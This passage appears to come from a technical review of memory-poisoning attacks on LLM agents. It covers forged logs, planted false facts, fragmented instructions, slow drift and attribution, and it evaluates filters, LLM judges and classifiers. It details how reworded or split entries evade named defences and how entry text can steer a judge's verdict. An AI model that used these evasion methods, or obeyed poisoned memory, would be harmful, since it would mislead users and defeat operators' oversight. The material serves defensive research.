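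|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, each | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Question answering | GPT-4o-mini | 52% | 52% | 46% | 6% |
| Shopping | GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 48% | 38% | 0% |

The keyword filter made no difference because a record of completed work contains none of the words typical of attacks. A-MemGuard, a published defence, compares entries and removes those that deviate from the majority, but it failed because the extra forged entries had become the majority. A version of A-MemGuard that uses an LLM judge also failed in all the medical trials. The question-answering and shopping agents resisted better even without a defence, which Karamchandani and colleagues attribute to the search results and product listings those agents could see when deciding.

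SENTINEL, the researchers' own defence, has five layers. The first four check keywords, source labels and a second set of patterns. In the medical test, removing any one of these four left attack success at 0%, while removing the fifth, the Reasoning Guard, brought it back to 100%. The Reasoning Guard gives each entry a score between 0 and 1 on five signals.

| Signal | What raises the score | Information needed |
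|---|---|---|
| Source anomaly | Text from outside that reads like the agent's own decision log | Text and source label |
| Self-reference mismatch | A claim of more earlier runs than the store has matching entries | Text and contents of the store |
| Phrase density | Many phrases typical of forged logs | Text |
| Implausible claims | A perfect record over a large number of runs | Text |
| Structure | A stock opening typical of forged logs | Text |

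Each signal has a weight of 0.2, and SENTINEL rejects an entry if the weighted sum exceeds 0.5:

F = 0.2 × (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅) > 0.5

Two signals at full strength add up to only 0.4, so a rejection requires at least three. This protects a genuine log that uses a few suspicious phrases. It also makes the defence fragile, because a forged entry that would otherwise trigger three signals gets through if one of them fails to trigger. The source anomaly signal did not trigger in these tests because the forged entries carried the agent's own label.

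SENTINEL rejected none of 326 benign records, though with a sample that size its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 1%. The researchers wrote or selected 26 of the records by hand and took the other 300 from agents with clean memories. Attack success was 0%, but Karamchandani and colleagues generated the forged entries from a small set of templates and derived the list of suspicious phrases from those same templates. The result therefore shows that SENTINEL recognises the templates, but it is little evidence of how the filter would handle forged records written by someone else.

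The paper reports that the Reasoning Guard gave no significant protection in a preliminary test against an attacker who knew the signals and paraphrased the entries. It suggests adding an LLM judge that checks what each entry claims, but leaves open how much time this would add and how many errors the judge would make.

Rahman and Kim (2026) followed this up with their own reconstruction of SENTINEL in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The reconstruction stopped all 180 attacks in the original style on each of three models, so it seems faithful. It did not lower the attack's success rate when the records were reworded. On GPT-4o, the attack succeeded in 295 of 300 trials without a defence and in all 300 with SENTINEL. The figures were 294 and 297 for GPT-4o-mini, and 133 both times for Llama-3.1-8B. An automated attacker that used a language model to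 generate new wordings also got past SENTINEL on its first attempt.

The reconstruction also prevented the agent from using 33% of its legitimate records, which seems to conflict with the 0 in 326 from the original study. The difference comes from the test material. Rahman and Kim used three styles of legitimate record, and SENTINEL rejected the one that resembled a formal audit log. The 33% is that style's share of the test records, so another agent could lose anywhere from none to nearly all of its records, depending on how often it writes in that style.

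The reworded records fooled the two GPT models in at least 98% of trials but the weaker Llama-3.1-8B in only 44%. According to Rahman and Kim, the smaller model often missed the implication that someone had done the check, which the records didn't state outright. All three models date from 2024, so we can't tell from this result whether today's much more capable models would accept such a record or question it.

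Rahman and Kim also built a detector that scored how closely an entry resembled the agent's ordinary notes. Genuine notes scored between 0.111 and 0.286 and reworded forgeries between 0.100 and 0.294, so no threshold could separate them. The detector compared only shared words, and one that compared meanings might do better. But a careful forgery and a genuine record can be the same sentence, differing only in whether the check it describes took place. The system can look that up if it logs its own actions somewhere the attacker cannot write to. SENTINEL's self-reference signal already does this on a small scale by comparing a claimed number of runs with the store. Rahman and Kim's own defence checks the whole claim against such a log, regardless of wording.

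### Plain false statements

The rewording least like a command is an ordinary but false statement, which contains no request and doesn't refer to earlier work. Karunanidhi tested this on LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions about long chat histories. The evidence for each question is somewhere in about 50 sessions, totaling roughly 115,000 tokens. Some questions require only a single fact, while others require the agent to combine several sessions, work out dates or notice that information has changed.

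Karunanidhi randomly sampled the 120 questions from this benchmark. A language model received each question with its true answer, invented a plausible wrong answer, and wrote three false exchanges. For example, one user has 20 Spotify playlists, but the false exchange gives the number as 15. The model wrote everything in a single pass, without testing it against the filter or the search. The 360 false entries made up 1.2% of the stored exchanges.

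All four stages of Aegis were active, and they refused none of the 360 entries. The entries' "untrusted" label was enough to trigger the LLM judge as well. The agent's accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300, or from 102 correct answers to 36. Only part of that loss came from the agent repeating the false answer. The agent was also instructed to abstain when its memories did not contain the answer, and Karunanidhi credits this caution with some of the 36 answers that remained correct. Ranking stored entries by provenance recovered part of the lost accuracy at best, and it had serious drawbacks.

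The same pipeline flagged 83.2% of the attacks in a separate set of hidden instructions, so the filter was not simply weak. It checked for instructions, secrets and malformed text, and the false entries contained none of these. Its judge's task was to recognise injections. Checking whether the user really had 15 playlists was not part of that task, and the judge had no means of doing it.

These numbers come from a developer testing his own product, on one memory system with one search model and one model answering the questions. The result reflects badly on Aegis, so it is more credible than a favourable one would be. His explanation is more convenient for a vendor, because it attributes the failure to content filters in general rather than to Aegis. Karunanidhi has published the code and the attack set, so others can repeat the experiment on a different system. He calls the measured damage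 a lower bound because the attacker never adapted to the defences.

### Can any text filter recognise a false statement?

Karunanidhi argues that a better content filter would not have solved the problem, because telling a false statement from a true one generally requires information from outside the text. For private facts this is correct, and it doesn't depend on the experiment. If one user has 15 playlists and another has 20, the sentence "You have 15 playlists on Spotify" is true in the first user's memory and false in the second's. A filter that sees only the sentence can't distinguish the two cases, so it must either accept the false entry or block the true one.

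The same reasoning limits what a filter can achieve on a whole collection of entries. For any filter that judges text alone,

recall − false positive rate ≤ d

Here d is the total variation distance between the false entries and the true ones, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how differently the two groups are worded. If the two groups are worded in exactly the same way, d is 0, and a filter that catches 80% of the false entries must also block at least 80% of the true ones. A larger or better-trained classifier can make fuller use of any differences in wording, but it is subject to the same limit.

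The false entries in Karunanidhi's test probably differed from the true ones in some ways. One language model wrote them all, reused the key words of each question and stated the same wrong answer three times. A classifier trained on such entries might learn to recognise them. Karunanidhi writes that no feature of vocabulary, structure or style separates false entries from true ones, but he didn't train a classifier to check. Even a successful classifier would only have learnt how this attacker writes, and another attacker could use a different model or copy the style of genuine entries.

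The argument is weaker for public facts. An LLM judge's training covers many of them, so it could reject an entry that gives the wrong capital of France. It might also detect a false claim about a well-known company or a common programming tool. The experiment doesn't measure how well a judge would do on public facts, because the questions in LongMemEval are mostly about the private life of an invented user, which no judge could have information about in advance. A judge's knowledge would be least reliable for recent events and obscure products, which are also what an agent is most likely to look up on the web.

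Karunanidhi adds that a filter would need the true answer to spot the false one, which would make the memory unnecessary. This overlooks the genuine exchanges, which were still in the store. In a variant of the test, the search returned 99% of the evidence even with the false entries present. A check that compared each new entry with related older ones could have detected that the memory now contained two different numbers of playlists.

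Such a check needs more than the text of one entry, and it can't determine which of the two numbers is right. People move house, change jobs and delete playlists, and 78 of the 500 LongMemEval questions deal with information that has changed in this way. If the system always kept the older entry, the agent would miss these changes, but if it always kept the newer one, the attacker's false entry would replace the true one. The system can keep both entries and ask the user about the conflict, but only if the memory already holds the true answer, because a false statement on a new subject doesn't contradict any existing entry.

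## Can an instruction be split across entries that each look harmless?

Fragmentation splits an instruction across several entries, unlike rewording, which changes how it looks within one. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, gives an example in which an agent learns three unremarkable things about a team's servers in three separate conversations. A genuine colleague could have written any one of these notes, but together they lead the agent to release software to an address that the attacker controls.

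A content filter decides on each entry alone, but the model reads a set. In the notation of *MemoryDojo* (2026), another benchmark, ρ(M, x) is what the memory system retrieves from the store M for the request x. Let f(m) be 1 if the filter blocks entry m and 0 if it accepts it, and let h(S, x) be 1 if the model does what the attacker wants after reading the set S. A fragmented attack succeeds when

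f(m) = 0 for every m in S, but h(S, x) = 1, where S = ρ(M, x)

A more accurate filter of the same kind would still have this problem. It accepts or rejects each entry on its own, so if it accepts everything in two separate stores, it also accepts everything in the two stores combined. But two harmless sets of entries can be harmful together, so the filter must either let some harmful combinations through or reject entries that are harmless on their own. Gao and colleagues reach the same conclusion about checks at write time.

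In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov and colleagues described a related way to evade chatbot censorship, "mosaic prompting", in which a user combines several permitted outputs into one that the censor would have blocked. They also argued that censoring outputs by their meaning can be undecidable, which means no program can do it correctly in every case. They concluded that developers should treat censorship as a security problem and not expect better detection models to solve it.

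Fragments in agent memory come together in the model's context, which the operator controls, so the operator can scan the combined text before the model reads it. Defenders lack this advantage against mosaic prompting, where a chatbot user can put the pieces together outside the system and no filter can check the result.

### Why the combinations can't be checked in advance

One could try to check every combination of entries when the agent writes to memory. The number of combinations grows too fast for this. A store of 1,000 entries contains 1,000!/(5! × 995!) different sets of five, or about 8.25 trillion. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) puts one call to an LLM judge at roughly two seconds, which gives these totals for calls made one after another:

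| Entries per combination | Combinations in a store of 1,000 | Time at two seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 33 minutes |
| 2 | 499,500 | 12 days |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | 10.5 years |
| 5 | 8,250,291,250,200 | About 523,000 years |

Checking only the combinations that contain the newest entry doesn't help enough. An entry added to a store of 1,000 belongs to about 41.4 billion sets of five, and checking them all would take about 2,600 years. Faster hardware and parallel calls would shorten these times, but not by enough to make the check practical.

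Almost none of these sets reach the model. Each search returns one set, so a scan at read time needs one judge call per search, whatever the size of the store. An agent that searches its memory 30 times during a task would spend an extra minute on scanning. That delay is acceptable for a background job but annoying in a conversation. *MEMSAD* (2026) compares its own detector, which adds about 2 milliseconds per write and nothing at retrieval, with a read-time defence that adds overhead to every query, and more of it as more entries are retrieved.

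A check at write time would take less compute if it compared a new entry only with the existing entries most similar to it. This relies on entries that answer the same query tending to resemble each other, so it would miss fragments that are each related to the query but hardly to one another.

### When the fragments meet

Whether the fragments reach the model together depends on the design of the memory. If the agent loads its whole memory file into every session, as Hermes does, they always do. But a file that holds only 8 to 15 entries is short enough for the operator to scan whole, either before each session or whenever the agent proposes a new entry. Scanning the file as it would look after the change can catch the attack when the last fragment arrives. The attacker also has limited space, since three fragments would take up a fifth or more of the file.

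In a vector store, the attack works only if a single query returns all the fragments. Suppose an attack needs three fragments and each has an independent 0.6 chance of appearing in the results. All three then appear in 21.6% of searches (0.6³). With five fragments, the figure falls to 7.8%. Splitting an instruction into more fragments makes each one look more harmless but makes the attack less reliable.

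The 21.6% figure assumes that the three fragments are retrieved independently, which is a simplification. Fragments about the same subject tend to appear together, which raises the chance of retrieving all three towards its maximum of 60%, but they also compete for a limited number of places in the results, which lowers it. Because entries persist, the attacker also gets more than one attempt. Over ten relevant queries, worded differently enough for the results to be independent, a 21.6% chance per query becomes a 91% chance that all three fragments are retrieved together at least once.

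Gao and colleagues measured how often split attacks fail because the memory search doesn't return every fragment. Their benchmark has 1,227 cases, 253 of which spread the attack over several entries. The search returned only three entries per query. Among the fragmented attacks on agents with write-time defences, 38.59% got their fragments into memory but failed because the search did not return them all. When the search returned them all, the fragments caused the harmful answer in 83.6% of cases.

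The table compares attacks that used a single openly harmful entry with attacks that were split across entries. The figures are the share of test tasks in which the agent gave the answer the attacker wanted, averaged over ten models.

| Defence | Single harmful entry | Fragmented attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.37% | 51.73% |
| PromptGuard, a small classifier | 12.57% | 30.38% |
| LLM judge at write time | 12.11% | 22.42% |
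| Consistency check at write time | 4.77% | 22.54% |
| Lower search ranking for untrusted channels | 43.70% | 17.04% |
| Consistency check, novelty filter and lower ranking together | 3.94% | 11.64% |

The consistency check compares each new entry with trusted entries in the store. It gives a high risk score to an entry that covers the same subject as a trusted one but contains a different address and uses words such as "replace". It stopped most of the openly harmful entries, but fragments often have none of these features.

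Ranking entries from untrusted channels lower did almost nothing against single-entry attacks, but it cut the success of fragmented attacks by two thirds. A fragmented attack fails if even one fragment drops out of the top three results, whereas a single harmful entry often stays in the results despite its lower score.

The write-time filters also made fragmented attacks less successful, because the attacker has to get every piece past them. But part of this effect may come from blocking entries indiscriminately. Gao and colleagues set the adjustable thresholds so that filters would keep about 85% of legitimate entries. A filter that blocked 15% of all entries at random would let all three fragments of an attack through only 61% of the time (0.85³). If every attack needed three fragments, random blocking alone would reduce the success rate from 51.73% to about 32%. With PromptGuard and four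 other filters in the study, the rate was between 30% and 32%. The LLM judge reduced it further, perhaps because it also received a summary of the existing memory and could sometimes connect a new fragment with earlier ones.

The undefended success rate of 51.73% probably overstates how often a first attempt would work. Human reviewers marked many fragmented cases for revision because the pieces did not produce the intended effect together, and dropped those they could not repair. The researchers narrowed 4,270 candidates to 253 final cases, partly by removing duplicates and balancing the set. It seems difficult to write notes that each look natural but reliably mislead the agent together.

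*FragFuse* (2026) reports that fragments in an agent's memory can get a forbidden request past the agent's access controls, and that two common kinds of detector did not stop this.

### Extraction can break an attack or complete it

These calculations assume that the memory system stores each fragment as the attacker wrote it, but a system that extracts or summarises text may drop, split or merge content first.

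If extraction drops a necessary fragment, the attack fails. If each of three fragments independently has an 80% chance of surviving, all three survive about half the time (0.8³ = 51.2%). An attacker who cannot observe the memory cannot directly tell which fragment is missing.

A memory system that splits text into smaller entries can make attacks harder or easier. Gao and colleagues tested three memory formats, one of which breaks each entry into facts of about a sentence and stores them separately. It resisted attacks better than a format that keeps whole entries, because the search might return only some of the facts. The results combine all attack types, so they don't show how much splitting affects fragmented attacks in particular. Splitting can also weaken the defence, because a paragraph that a filter would recognise as an attack may become several sentences that each pass, even if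 the attacker didn't split the instruction. This is another reason to scan the original text as well as the finished entries.

If the agent merges three fragments into one summary, the attacker needs the search to return only that summary instead of all three fragments. In the earlier example, this raises the chance of retrieving the whole instruction from 21.6% to 60%. Merging can also help the defender, because a filter that checks the summary can examine the whole instruction at once. In Gao and colleagues' third format, each episode is summarized, but their consistency and novelty filters admitted these summaries without checking them.

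An agent can also draw a wrong general rule from separate experiences. *MemForm* (2026) tests whether a one-sided selection of experiences leads an agent to store a policy that applies too broadly. Checking each experience on its own might reveal nothing wrong, because the mistake arises only when the agent generalises from them.

### Slow drift

An attacker can also change a single item little by little. Slow drift was one of four attack types in the University of Calgary's 2,614 simulated attack sequences, along with chain poisoning, policy rewriting and backdoor triggering. The study appeared in *IEEE Access*, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026). Homeland Security News Wire reports that evaluations of single steps could miss slow drift and backdoor triggering in particular. Neither account gives a detection rate, so it isn't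 clear how often such evaluations missed slow drift. The Russian article also points out that the simulated attacks don't show how common such attacks are in practice.

A filter that checks each change separately can miss their combined effect. Suppose an agent's memory contains a spending limit of £100 and the filter accepts any change of up to 5%. After 15 increases of 5%, the limit is £208, although every change passed. A filter that compared each new value with the original £100 would block the second increase.

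A scan of the retrieved entries would not catch this if each new value replaces the old one. The store then contains only the latest limit, which looks as ordinary as the first. The defender needs a history of changes or a user-approved reference value. Legitimate values also change, so the user has to confirm a new reference now and then. The Russian article recommends testing the writes to memory, the agent's answers and its later tool actions as one sequence.

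### Finding the responsible entry afterwards

If an attack gets through, the operator will find it hard to identify the cause when the malicious text looks legitimate. In tests reported in *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), three agents shared a vector store and produced a report together. The attacker uploaded one document written like a company policy, and it led the agents to include customer or patient identifiers that the rules prohibited. The researchers argue that an organisation would blame the model and retrain it, while the document stayed in memory.

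This attack uses a single entry rather than several fragments, but it is relevant because the document looks legitimate and the harm appears only in what the agents write after reading it. The test set contains 70 such documents, 50 about finance and 20 about health records. The researchers designed them to pass filters, then ran four safety classifiers at upload, at each of three searches and on the finished report.

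Two of the classifiers, AprielGuard and Granite Guardian, flagged nothing at any point, although AprielGuard's training had specifically covered memory poisoning. The abstract reports zero detections for all four classifiers, but in the detailed results LlamaGuard 3 flagged 20% of the finished reports, and WildGuard flagged 30% of the reports and 14% of the documents at upload. The paper counts only 65 of the 70 documents as valid attacks, because the main test model disclosed the identifiers even without the other five documents.

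It is also unclear how the documents were selected. Three people who didn't know the purpose of the study rated the automatically generated documents for plausibility and concern. According to the appendix, a concern score of 5 meant "no concern whatsoever", yet the researchers kept documents that scored 2.5 or less. As written, this would select the most worrying documents, so either the scale or the cutoff is presumably misreported.

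To find the cause of a violation, Ahad and colleagues propose Counterfactual Composition Testing. It ignores what the entries say and tests what happens without them:

1. Run the agents three times with the full memory. Stop if fewer than two runs produce the violation, because there is no stable effect to explain.
2. Rank the entries by how often the search retrieves them.
3. Remove the highest-ranked entry and run the agents three more times. If at most one run still produces the violation, name that entry as the cause.
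4. Otherwise put the entry back and repeat the third step with the next one, until a removal works or no entries remain.

The researchers tried this on 25 attack scenarios and 14 benign ones. In one attack scenario the violation did not recur reliably, so there was nothing to attribute. The method identified the right entry in 21 of the other 24 (87.5%). In the three failures, the model kept including patient identifiers after the removal, apparently because it was following the pattern of earlier reports that the agents had written back to memory.

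The method raised no false alarms in the 14 benign scenarios, but with so few scenarios the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 19%. A benign scenario is also an easy test if it produces no violation, because the method then stops at the first step. A violation caused by something outside memory would be a harder test.

The published result is the last of six runs. The researchers changed the number of trials and replaced a test entry between runs, then reported the first run that met all their criteria. Two earlier runs had one false alarm each. The method found between 76% and 84% of all 25 attacks, depending on the run. The changes may have been reasonable, but testing on new scenarios would give a fairer estimate.

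The method removes one entry at a time, so how well it works against fragments depends on how they combine. If the attack needs every fragment, removing any one stops the harm, and the method identifies that fragment. The operator still has to find the others, which remain in the store and could become harmful again if the attacker replaces the missing one. If several entries can each cause the harm on their own, removing one doesn't stop it, and the method identifies nothing.

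Testing pairs of entries would solve some of these cases but take many more runs. The store in the experiment held 90 ordinary documents and the planted one, so removing entries one at a time takes at most 276 runs of the three agents. Removing each possible pair takes up to 12,285. Ahad and colleagues suggest searching the most likely combinations first, but they have not tested this.

### Does hiding an entry make it ineffective?

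Ahad and colleagues also propose a way to spot a harmful entry before it does damage. A document that is meant to influence three agents with different tasks has to appear in the results of three different queries, whereas most ordinary documents are relevant to only one. Their monitor scores each document's "wide retrieval coverage":

WRC(m) = (1/6) × the sum of d(qᵢ, qⱼ) over all ordered pairs of different queries that both retrieve m

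Three queries form six ordered pairs. The cosine distance between two queries, d, ranges from 0 for vectors in the same direction to 2 for vectors in opposite directions. The researchers report scores of 1.48 to 1.54 for attack documents and 0 for ordinary ones, and set the threshold at 1.4848.

They argue that an attacker cannot escape this monitor without weakening the attack, and call this the Retrieval-Coverage Dilemma. Under their theorem, narrowing a document until it scores below the threshold never increases the attack's success rate, and leaves the rate unchanged only if it was already at its minimum.

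The paper gives no proof of this theorem, which is too strong as stated. An attacker who narrows a document can also make it more convincing to the agent that still retrieves it, so the success rate could stay the same or rise. The paper's own data also count against the broader claim that evasion ends the harm. It lists 13 entries that only two of the three queries retrieved, and each still increased the share of outputs containing the prohibited identifier. By the formula, such a document scores at most 2/3, far below the threshold. In its results over several sessions, the paper concludes that the attack takes full effect as soon as one agent retrieves the document.

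The reported scores don't fit the formula either. For three query vectors of length 1, the squared length of their sum is 3 + 2(c₁₂ + c₁₃ + c₂₃), where each c is the cosine between two of them. This can't be negative, so the average cosine is at least −0.5. The average distance is 1 minus the average cosine, so it can't exceed 1.5, but the paper reports a score of 1.544. The researchers must have calculated something other than the formula they printed.

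The experiments give the idea some support. The researchers made 25 narrowed variants of five attack documents. Eleven fell below the monitor's threshold, and all eleven lost their effect. But the researchers wrote the variants themselves, and an adaptive attacker would keep looking for one that works. The monitor separated harmful from ordinary documents perfectly, but the test used 18 attack documents and only eight ordinary ones, and the researchers chose the threshold on the same data. A real company guideline that applies to every report would also appear in many searches and might trigger the monitor.

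Even a correct version of the theorem would not cover fragmentation. Ahad and colleagues acknowledge that several narrow entries, each aimed at a different agent, could all stay below the threshold while the harm continued. The dilemma also assumes several agents with different queries, but a single agent needs to retrieve the harmful content only once.

### Scanning what the search returns

*MemShield*, by Deshmukh and Das, reports the closest test of a defence that examines retrieved entries as a group. Their system first checks the retrieved batch's metadata for signs such as several entries from the same writers, arrival in a short burst, or similar contexts. An LLM judge then examines only the borderline batches. A judge that checked entries one at a time had a recall of 31% with Llama 3.1 70B and zero with Mistral 7B, while the metadata check reached at least 93% with both. Across 12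 attacks and 48 combinations of model, search method and dataset, the full system raised median recall from 30% to 100% and needed 67.8% fewer judge calls.

These results concern coordinated poisoning, which also includes attacks with several entries that are harmful on their own. The metadata check works because the entries arrive in a recognisable pattern. An attacker who spread them over weeks and unrelated web pages would presumably be harder to detect. The system's calibration limits the false positive rate on batches to about 8.2%, so an agent that searched its memory 50 times a day could have up to about four false alarms daily.

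*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) adds a screen at retrieval and reports a sharp drop in the success of the attack it studies, but a screen can detect a split instruction only if it checks the entries together. *DriftGuard* (2026) aims to measure, while the agent is working, how much each retrieved entry contributes to a change in the agent's behaviour. *The Price of Safety* (2026) mentions systems that answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combine the answers. This keeps the fragments apart while the model works on each answer, but makes legitimate questions that depend on several notes harder to answer.

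None of these studies measures how well an LLM judge recognises a split instruction when it reads the retrieved entries together. Gao and colleagues' judge checked entries as they were saved, and their retrieval defence changed the ranking without checking the text for signs of an attack. The studies also give no false positive rate for scanning retrieved entries together. That rate could be high, because ordinary notes about payments, servers or access rights may also look suspicious in combination.

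Scanning the entries together would have a limit even with a perfect judge of attacks. In the example of the team's servers, the combined text describes a faster server and gives its address but contains no command. Whether it is harmful depends on who owns the address, so the judge would need outside information, such as a list of approved addresses, just as it would for a false statement in a single entry. Scanning the set should help most when the fragments add up to an instruction that a filter would have blocked in one piece.

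Researchers could test this directly by having a judge read the fragments of each of Gao and colleagues' 253 cases, once separately and once together, along with an equal number of legitimate sets on the same subjects. The difference in recall would measure how much reading the fragments together helps, and the legitimate sets the judge flagged would indicate how many useful retrievals this would block.

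## How much more do model-based classifiers catch?

Unlike a pattern scanner, which catches only the wording its developers listed, a model-based classifier can recognise instructions it was not trained on. How often it does so depends on the attack, the model and the training data.

### From text to score to decision

A small fine-tuned classifier splits an entry into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. Successive layers of the network adjust these numbers according to the surrounding tokens, so "ignore" is represented differently in "ignore the typo" and "ignore your rules". A final layer produces two raw values, z₁ for "attack" and z₀ for "harmless", and the software converts them into a score between 0 and 1:

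score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z₁ − z₀)))

If z₁ is 1.2 and z₀ is −0.8, the score is 0.88. A filter blocks this entry if its threshold is 0.5 and stores it if its threshold is 0.9.

The score mainly measures how closely a text resembles the attacks in the training data, although it looks like a probability. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) found that PIGuard, a classifier of this type, gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a tool's harmless reply that it had updated a password.

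Small classifiers also have a length limit, often 512 tokens. Some ignore everything after that point, while Meta's Prompt Guard splits a long text into segments and uses the highest score. A typical entry in Hermes is far shorter than 512 tokens, but a web page can be longer, so a filter that scans pages before the agent reads them should check every segment.

### Why a judge can be influenced by the text

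An LLM judge outputs its verdict as text, so getting a numerical score takes an extra step. Developers can request a confidence value in the prompt, as in Aegis, or have software calculate a score. Liu had the judges answer "Yes" or "No", then divided the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of both answers to get the score.

Developers can change what a judge looks for by editing its prompt, and they can add context such as the user's request. The verdict depends heavily on the question in the prompt. Liu asked the judges whether a text tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. One judge caught 69% of one group of code attacks but only 1% of the attacks that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. Liu tested only one prompt, and a broader question might have caught more of the second kind.

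A judge is a language model, so prompt injection can influence it too. Dash and colleagues explain that such models process all input as one sequence of tokens, with no structural boundary between instructions and data. Text in an entry can therefore work as an instruction to the judge about its verdict. Damianakis and Psounis report that OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre now publicly say prompt injection can be contained but not solved.

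A developer can limit the damage by giving the judge no tools, accepting only a fixed set of verdicts and quarantining the entry if the judge returns anything else. But an attacker may only need to change the judge's verdict from "Yes" to "No", which is a permitted answer. Running a small classifier alongside the judge helps, because a classifier produces a number and doesn't follow instructions. An entry that comments on its own safety is also suspicious, since ordinary notes have little reason to.

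### The write-path benchmark

In August 2026, Karunanidhi published a comparison of ten configurations on five collections of text. Two contain attacks. One of these, from the company deepset, has 399 harmless texts and 263 direct injections, which address the model as a user would. The other is a sample of 250 indirect injections from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the content that an agent's tools return. The remaining three contain 1,839 harmless texts.

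Every configuration had to either flag or allow each text. The table gives the recall.

| Configuration | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 0% |
| Simple regular expressions | 14.4% | 0% |
| ProtectAI DeBERTa v2 | 41.4% | 66.0% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 22.8% | 0% |
| LLM Guard | 41.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 82.9% | 67.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 75.7% | 93.2% |
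| Aegis without its LLM judge | 14.4% | 62.0% |
| Aegis with GPT-4o-mini | 67.7% | 74.4% |
| Aegis with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.1% | 83.2% |

The judges caught more than five times as many direct injections as the regular expressions, which caught 38. The small classifiers' results varied much more than the judges' did. Prompt Guard 2 caught 60 direct injections but, like the regular expressions, no indirect ones. LLM Guard and ProtectAI's detector had almost identical results, probably because both run on a DeBERTa model.

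GPT-4o-mini caught 19 more direct injections than Claude Haiku 4.5 but 65 fewer indirect ones. Memory poisoning through web pages and tool output more closely resembles indirect injection, so the indirect results are more relevant to agent memory.

### What each stage of Aegis contributed

Karunanidhi also switched on the stages of Aegis one at a time.

| Active stages | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
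|---|---|---|
| Length, structure and encoding checks | 0% | 0% |
| The above and the secrets detector | 0% | 62.0% |
| The above and the injection rules | 14.4% | 62.0% |
| The above and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.1% | 83.2% |

The secrets detector caught all 155 of the indirect injections that were detected before the LLM stage, because they contained strings that looked like credentials. It would miss similar attacks without such strings, so the 62% depends largely on how the InjecAgent examples were worded. The rules intended to detect injections found none of the indirect ones, and on direct injections they had the same recall as the simple regular expressions.

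The LLM stage with Claude Haiku 4.5 then found 53 of the 95 indirect injections that remained, so the full pipeline missed 42 of the 250. The same model used alone as a judge missed only 17, which means it caught at least 25 attacks that got through the pipeline. Since any stage can flag a text, adding stages to an unchanged judge can't lower recall. The judge inside Aegis must therefore have used a different prompt or threshold, or must not have checked every text. Operators should test the whole pipeline as configured rather than rely on the judge's standalone recall.

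The stages run in this order mainly for speed. The first three together took tens of microseconds per text, while the DeBERTa detectors took roughly 200 milliseconds. But there is little protection against reworded instructions in entries that skip the judge.

The benchmark provides little evidence about evasion because its two attack collections were not designed to test encoding, rewording or fragmentation. Karunanidhi built a test with an adaptive attacker but did not complete it in time for publication, and calls it the most valuable missing measurement. Both collections have also been public since 2023 or 2024, so the judges may have been trained on some of the attacks.

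### Recall on one benchmark is a poor guide to another

Liu's October 2026 study suggests that the results in the table above would differ with other attacks. Liu ran fifteen detectors and two LLM judges on AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulate agents using tools, and on BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code with planted instructions. For the two agent benchmarks, Liu first replayed the correct tool calls without a language model to get outputs known to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks, repeated the calls and labelled every output that changed as an injection.

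To make the detectors comparable, Liu set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of the harmless texts in the same benchmark. The table shows the recall of six of the seventeen systems at that setting.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI DeBERTa v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
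| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA but caught almost nothing on AgentDojo. Liu used Kendall's τ to measure how closely the benchmarks agreed in their rankings of detectors. τ is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, and only 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks.

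Liu and Karunanidhi both used attacks from InjecAgent, but the same two detectors ranked in opposite order in their tests. ProtectAI's detector found 66.0% of the attacks in Karunanidhi's test and 10.1% in Liu's, while Prompt Guard 2 found none in Karunanidhi's and about 60% in Liu's. Different thresholds probably explain much of this. At its default threshold, ProtectAI's detector flagged two thirds of the harmless outputs from τ-bench, so Liu had to raise the threshold a long way to bring that down to 1%. Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of them, so Liu could lower its threshold. The texts also differed, because Liu planted the attacks inside product names in τ-bench's database records.

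Training data explains much of the rest. PIGuard's training set contained 1,116 inputs from BIPIA and 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, although the InjecAgent instructions appeared as short prompts instead of parts of a tool's output. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the τ-bench outputs with an instruction from its training set and 55.8% of those with a new one, so training on the wording did not help. Liu found no attack text from any of the three benchmarks in five public datasets used to train the Horizon-Labs detector. Those datasets did contain instructions planted in documents and tool output, and this detector did best on both agent benchmarks.

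A memory entry has yet another form, usually a sentence or two in the agent's own style, without the surrounding page or record. A detector trained on tool output may do much worse on these entries, and Liu's results can't be used to predict how much worse. Developers who want a classifier for agent memory should therefore train and test it on entries from their own agent.

### Encoded instructions

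A model-based classifier should detect some disguised attacks better than a pattern scanner, because one misspelt word doesn't remove all the evidence of an attack. Creanga and Dinu's homoglyph test showed that small classifiers are still vulnerable to altered characters, so they need normalised text too.

An LLM judge can also sometimes decode text in formats that the scanner has no decoder for. But a small judge may not be able to decode everything that a much stronger agent can, so it may accept a passage that it finds meaningless but the agent can later read. Prompting the judge to flag text it can't interpret can reduce this risk, though it will then also flag checksums and test data.

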